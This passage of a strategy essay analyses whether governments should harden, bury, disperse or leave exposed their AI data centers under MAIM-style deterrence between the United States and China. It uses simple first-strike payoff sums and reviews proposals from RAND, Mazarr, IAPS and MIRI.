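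Under the formula for striking first, sheltering data centers can make an attack more attractive or less. Take two equal rivals who would each lose 100 in a full attack on their data centers and gain 20 from the other's loss, and whose retaliation doesn't depend on AI. Neither gains by attacking. If one shelters its data centers so well that a full attack would cause it a loss of only 15, it comes out 5 ahead by striking. Suppose instead that both fight largely with AI, so that a country hit first could do only 30 percent as much damage in retaliation (r = 0.3). Each will then strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 11 percent. If each shelters the machines its armed forces need and r rises to 0.8, that threshold rises to 71 percent.

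The advice about cities came from one school of strategists. Ford (2026) recalls that the theorist Keith Payne divided American thinkers into those who found deterrence easy and those who found it difficult, and put Schelling, Brodie and Jervis in the first group. They thought mutual deterrence was simple to arrange and would work predictably. Wohlstetter, who called the balance delicate, fits better in the second group. Anyone who shares his doubts will hesitate to rely on exposed data centers to keep the peace, even if they really are hostages.

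### Could anyone bury a gigawatt?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the time and cost of building data centers underground would discourage most governments. They estimated that a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

Several hundred billion dollars looks too high a price for burying a single site, but it is believable for a whole country. Ordinary construction cost about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, or about $11 billion per gigawatt, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). At the $25,000 to $40,000 per chip given by Fortune (2026), the chips for a gigawatt would add at most about $30 billion. Thirty gigawatts, the top of Epoch AI's range for American needs in late 2027, would cost about $320 billion to build above ground, and if burial only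 doubled that, it would add another $320 billion.

The delay matters more than the money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. As a rough guide, a gigawatt site would lose ten times as much, or $5 billion, for each year of delay. If that site would normally take two years to build, tripling the time would lose about $20 billion. Its owner would also fall behind competitors, because the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, a site planned to match the largest would have a quarter of its computing power if it opened fourteen months late.

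A data center also has to get rid of heat, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. Removing a gigawatt with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 metric tons of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. Today that water releases its heat in giant outdoor cooling towers. Developers also put the sites near power plants because, Fortune reports, the existing grid can't supply them. An attacker who couldn't reach the chips could still hit the towers, the transformers or the power lines. A few places are easier to protect. The Lefdal data center in Norway occupies an old mine and cools its machines with cold water from a fjord, but it still needs pipes and cables that reach the surface.

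Companies today use bunkers to protect data. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes one firm's design, modeled on the Atlas-F missile silos of the early 1960s, with nine-foot concrete walls 200 feet underground. Such a bunker can keep bank records safe but is far too small for a frontier training run. The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites revived interest in bunkers, but Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, still called them a specialized niche and an expensive solution.

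Depth doesn't guarantee survival either. In June 2025, American bombers dropped twelve of their heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant under about 80 meters of rock, and officials later disagreed about how much damage the bombs had done. Fordow needed only a tiny fraction of a large AI site's electricity, so it was much easier to bury. As far as is publicly known, China has no bomber that could carry out a similar strike on a site in Nebraska. If both countries buried their data centers, China would know that the American ones were safer.

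Cheaper protection could help a good deal. The drones that crippled the Gulf data centers carried small warheads, and nets, blast walls and a few air defense guns might have stopped some of them. Spare parts may matter more than walls. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says the wait for a new transformer has grown from under a year to more than four years, though elsewhere it puts the wait at more than two. It also says that only two American factories can make the largest units and that China produces over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel. It recommends a reserve of transformers and other grid parts, which would shorten outages caused by missiles or storms.

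Keeping copies of data and model weights in other places is the cheapest protection. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that when Russian missiles threatened Ukraine's command centers, Ukraine moved its intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept fighting. The model weights and chips an army needs to run its AI could fit in a few modest shelters, so governments can protect the compute needed for retaliation much more easily than the compute that trains the next model.

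### The argument for leaving data centers alone

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening data centers is not only expensive but also sends rivals a signal. They say a state that hardened its data centers despite warnings and offers to negotiate would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A government that wants to avoid alarming others should therefore not build the hardened data centers that a racing government would build.

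That signal was clearer before March 2026. Since the drone strikes in the Gulf, every operator has had an innocent reason to add blast walls. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had already asked Washington to defend its most important data centers about as well as ports and air bases, without mentioning a race to superintelligence. A Chinese analyst would have trouble telling whether new defenses reflected ordinary caution or a government's bid for dominance. The kind of protection could help the analyst tell the difference. Nets and walls protect against drones, but only a government that expected a great power to attack with heavy missiles or bombs would put a training campus under a mountain.

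Robert Jervis analyzed this difficulty in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. He thought the dilemma was mildest when states could tell defensive measures from offensive ones. With data centers they often can't, because the same walls would protect a cloud service or a bid for dominance from saboteurs.

Burial also takes years, and rivals can watch it happen. Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor had its fuel, partly because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A government that saw its rival's best training sites going underground might feel the same pressure to attack before the work was finished. Two governments could ease that pressure by hardening their sites slowly and together, but a country that is far ahead has little reason to wait for one that is behind.

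Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS lists measures that would suit someone who wants MAIM to work. One is to stop short of the highest grade of computer security, which aims to keep out even the most capable states. If foreign agencies can monitor a project and disrupt it with software, they have less need of more dangerous options such as missiles. The drawback, as with espionage, is that the rival can also steal the model.

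### The argument for survivability

The opposite view, that data centers should be built to survive an attack, has come mostly from RAND, where the worry about exposed bombers began. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can retaliate afterward, so nobody has to launch it on a doubtful warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to AI. They think the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself a danger to the United States. They propose to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient and by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win or slow it.

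Resilience of this kind lowers two quantities in the formula. If the industry can absorb an attack, its rival gains less by striking. If the country can also cope with a rival's new weapons, it has less to fear from coming second, so its own G falls and it has less reason to strike or to race. The second effect may be more valuable, but it reassures only the country that invests. American resilience does little to calm a Chinese leader who fears American superintelligence. Following Schelling's advice to buy the other partner a padlock would mean helping China feel safe in second place. That would do more, but few people in Washington would vote to pay for it.

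Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would write the promise into its doctrine. Both would cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that neither seemed intent on subjugating the other. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and would spend more on finding out what China was doing. Above all, it would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI sites, and prepare society for cyberattacks and accidents.

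He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The physical measures could make a promise not to attack believable, because a government that would gain nothing by attacking has no reason to break its word. This is the strongest part of his proposal, and a MAIM agreement lacks it because MAIM requires each side to remain able and willing to attack.

But Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese projects while concealing parts of its own. If Beijing followed the same advice, each government would know less about the other and speculate more. Protection from bombs doesn't require secrecy, so a government could avoid most of this problem by hardening its sites openly, as the superpowers did with their missile silos.

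His comparison with nuclear peace is also too broad. He says that resilience would reproduce the true source of that peace, which was guaranteed retaliation. But American and Chinese retaliation hardly depends on data centers yet, so hardening a commercial training campus today is more like defending a city like Detroit than hiding a missile submarine. The reason to harden it is that this lowers what a rival would gain from a strike, whereas striking Detroit never offered such a gain.

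### What partial protection does to the sums

No shelter is perfect, so it helps to ask how much protection would be enough. Let s be the share of the exposed compute that an attack would actually destroy, and suppose it is the same on both sides. Let K be the fixed cost of attacking at all, which an attacker pays however much it destroys. K includes the weapons, the condemnation and the risk of a wider war. If that war would cost 1,000, a 1.5 percent chance of it is enough to make K equal to 15. A strike then pays if

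s(G − rL) > K

In the earlier example, the trailing state would gain 60 from the leader's loss and lose 40 in return, a net gain of 20. If K is 15 and an attack destroys everything, the net gain exceeds K, so the state has reason to strike. If both sides have protected half of their compute, the net gain falls to 10, which is less than K, so the state doesn't strike. The break-even point is an attack that destroys 75 percent of the compute, so sheltering a little over a quarter of it on each side is enough to remove the incentive to strike.

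It matters a great deal which side shelters its data centers. The next table keeps K at 15 and halves the damage to whichever side has sheltered.

| Who has protected half of its compute | Gain from the leader's loss | Loss to the leader's counterattack | Net result of striking for the trailing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | +5 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | −5 |
| Only the leader | 30 | 40 | −25 |
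| Only the trailing state | 60 | 20 | +25 |

Hardening the leading state's data centers is stabilizing because it protects what the trailing state wants to destroy. When the trailing state hardens its own, it protects the little it has left to lose and so becomes more tempted to attack. On this account, if the United States is ahead, American hardening is stabilizing and Chinese hardening is destabilizing. Chinese negotiators would not welcome that conclusion, so an agreement could hardly state it openly.

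The same protection weakens the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain a racing state. In an earlier example, a state could spend 20 on a project that would bring it dominance worth 100, and would go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage was above 80 percent. If protection cuts that chance to 50 percent, the state expects a net gain of 30 and races. In the example above, the trailing state no longer gains from a first strike once the chance of success falls to 75 percent, but at that level the leader still expects to gain by racing.

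A higher K would let both governments leave more compute exposed without making a strike worthwhile. With K at 17, the break-even share is 85 percent, and at any share between 80 and 85 percent a saboteur could probably ruin the project but would lose by doing so. The leader can work this out too, so it won't believe the threat. A threat to attack a racing state is believable only if the attacker would gain by carrying it out, and in that case the data center is a first-strike target.

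The solution is to make G depend on what the owner does. In an earlier example, a site was worth 60 to a rival if it was training a decisive model and 2 if it only served customers. A rival that knew what the site was doing would gain by attacking in the first case and lose heavily in the second, so the owner could avoid an attack by not training such a model. This is how MAIM is supposed to work. But the rival must be able to check what the site is doing, so MAIM depends much more on inspection than on leaving sites exposed.

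### Out in the desert

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to build large data centers far from cities, and companies are doing so because that is where they can find land and power. According to Fortune, a typical data center before the AI boom was a single building in a city. The new ones are going up on hundreds or thousands of acres in the Texas Hill Country, the Arizona desert and Wyoming.

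Building data centers far from people would save lives if deterrence failed, which is a serious reason to do it. The review for IAPS recommends remote sites to people who want MAIM to work, on the ground that an attacker could sabotage such sites with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. Those lower risks would also encourage an attacker. Far fewer deaths would weaken the demand for revenge, which would lower K.

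With K at 5 instead of 15, the trailing state profits from a strike that destroys more than a quarter of the leader's compute.

| Fixed cost of attacking (K) | Share of compute above which a strike pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent |
| 15 | 75 percent |
| 20 or more | None |

Moving a campus to the desert could undo much of the benefit of hardening it, because an attack there would kill fewer people. Two events in 2019 suggest that governments react more strongly to deaths than to lost machines. In June, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment because it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, and within a week the United States had killed Qassem Soleimani,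 Iran's most important general. The comparison is loose, because Soleimani's killing also followed other provocations and a $40 billion data center is worth far more than a drone. Still, a Chinese planner who wanted to hurt American AI without starting a world war would prefer a target with few people on site.

The missile silos were remote too, but destroying them would have taken nuclear weapons, and the fallout would have killed millions of people downwind. Ordinary missiles or drones could wreck an undefended data center and kill hardly anyone.

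Hardly anyone would recommend the opposite policy of building data centers among apartment blocks so that an attack would be an atrocity. The law of war tells governments to keep military objectives away from crowded places where they can, and Ramsey's objection to tying babies to bumpers applies here too. A government could raise K in less repellent ways. It could threaten severe retaliation, though it might not be believed if an attack destroyed only a building. It could also host resident foreign inspectors. Schelling wrote that the small American garrison in West Berlin could do little to stop a Soviet army, but its deaths would bring the United States into the war. Inspectors from several countries would help deter an attack on a data center in a similar way, and if their governments suddenly called them home, the owner would have warning. In December 1998, United Nations inspectors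 left Iraq hours before American and British bombing began.

### Designs in between

Dispersal is the simplest compromise. Suppose the trailing state would gain a net 20 from destroying all of the leader's compute, before counting an attack cost of 1 per site. A strike on ten equal sites would cost 10 and be worthwhile, but with forty sites, each would be worth only 0.5, half the cost of attacking it. The same logic applies to single-warhead missiles. Unlike a protective shell, dispersal leaves everything in view. Training is harder to disperse, however. If developers ever learn to spread one run cheaply over many distant sites, dispersal will protect a racing state as well as a peaceful one. The review for IAPS accordingly lists distributed training among measures for people who would rather race than be deterred.

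A second design would leave the big training campuses exposed and protect everything else. Banks, hospitals and military systems would run on sheltered or scattered machines, so an attack on a training site would cause little civilian suffering and leave the ability to retaliate intact. This resembles the ABM Treaty, which let each superpower protect a field of missiles and little else. Engineers could partly prevent large training runs on the protected machines by giving them only slow links to one another, since such runs need fast ones.

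Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a fleet of AI systems doing research on their own, but such a fleet needs much the same machines as a chat service. A country that sheltered enough chips to serve its whole economy would have sheltered enough to cross that line. The protected reserve would have to be small, perhaps only what the armed forces and emergency services need, and civilian services would rely on backups, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf had to.

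Barnett and Scher would prefer to replace the threat of sabotage with an "Off Switch", their term for the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let governments monitor dangerous AI work everywhere and halt it together, for instance by controlling specialized chips. They think the risk of war would be low under this system, but concede that it would be difficult to build and would slow the benefits of AI.

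A literal switch that either government could throw alone would be a bad idea. It would cost nothing to use and kill nobody, so K would be close to zero. Suppose again that the leader's compute is worth 60 to the trailing state if it is training a decisive model and 2 if it only serves customers, and that the trailing state would lose 40 to the leader's retaliation. With K at 15, the trailing state gains by attacking only if it is over 91 percent sure that the leader is doing the dangerous work, but with K near zero, about 66 percent would be enough. A switch that needed both governments' consent would avoid this, but the racing government would refuse. One solution is a short shutdown that either side could trigger and inspectors could end. A week's interruption would gain a rival almost nothing and give both governments time to find out what is going on.

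Someone would still have to decide what justified a shutdown or a strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay in a series whose authors speak for themselves and not for the institute, gives seven conditions for deterrence to succeed:

1. A state can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can see when it crosses.
3. Both sides know where the line is.
4. The rival is able to carry out its threat.
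5. The rival is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is larger than the gain from crossing.
7. The state being threatened responds to costs and benefits.

Leaving data centers exposed helps with the fourth condition and a little with the sixth, but does nothing for the first three, where the essay finds MAIM weakest. Developers can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training, so even they would struggle to tell when a model has crossed a line set at some level of ability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspection. The essay calls this circular, because a rival can't threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect.

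He doubts the fourth condition as well. Even Stuxnet, by his account, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. He grants that this is a small sample, and players in a game know that nobody will really bomb them.

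He proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in one place. Satellites can see a gigawatt campus years before anyone could train a dangerous model there, so the second condition becomes much easier to meet. Limiting the size of sites would also leave fewer targets worth a first strike. He acknowledges that his version would rule out most of what the companies are trying to build, since its purpose is to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on a size limit, which Colossus 2 would probably already exceed.
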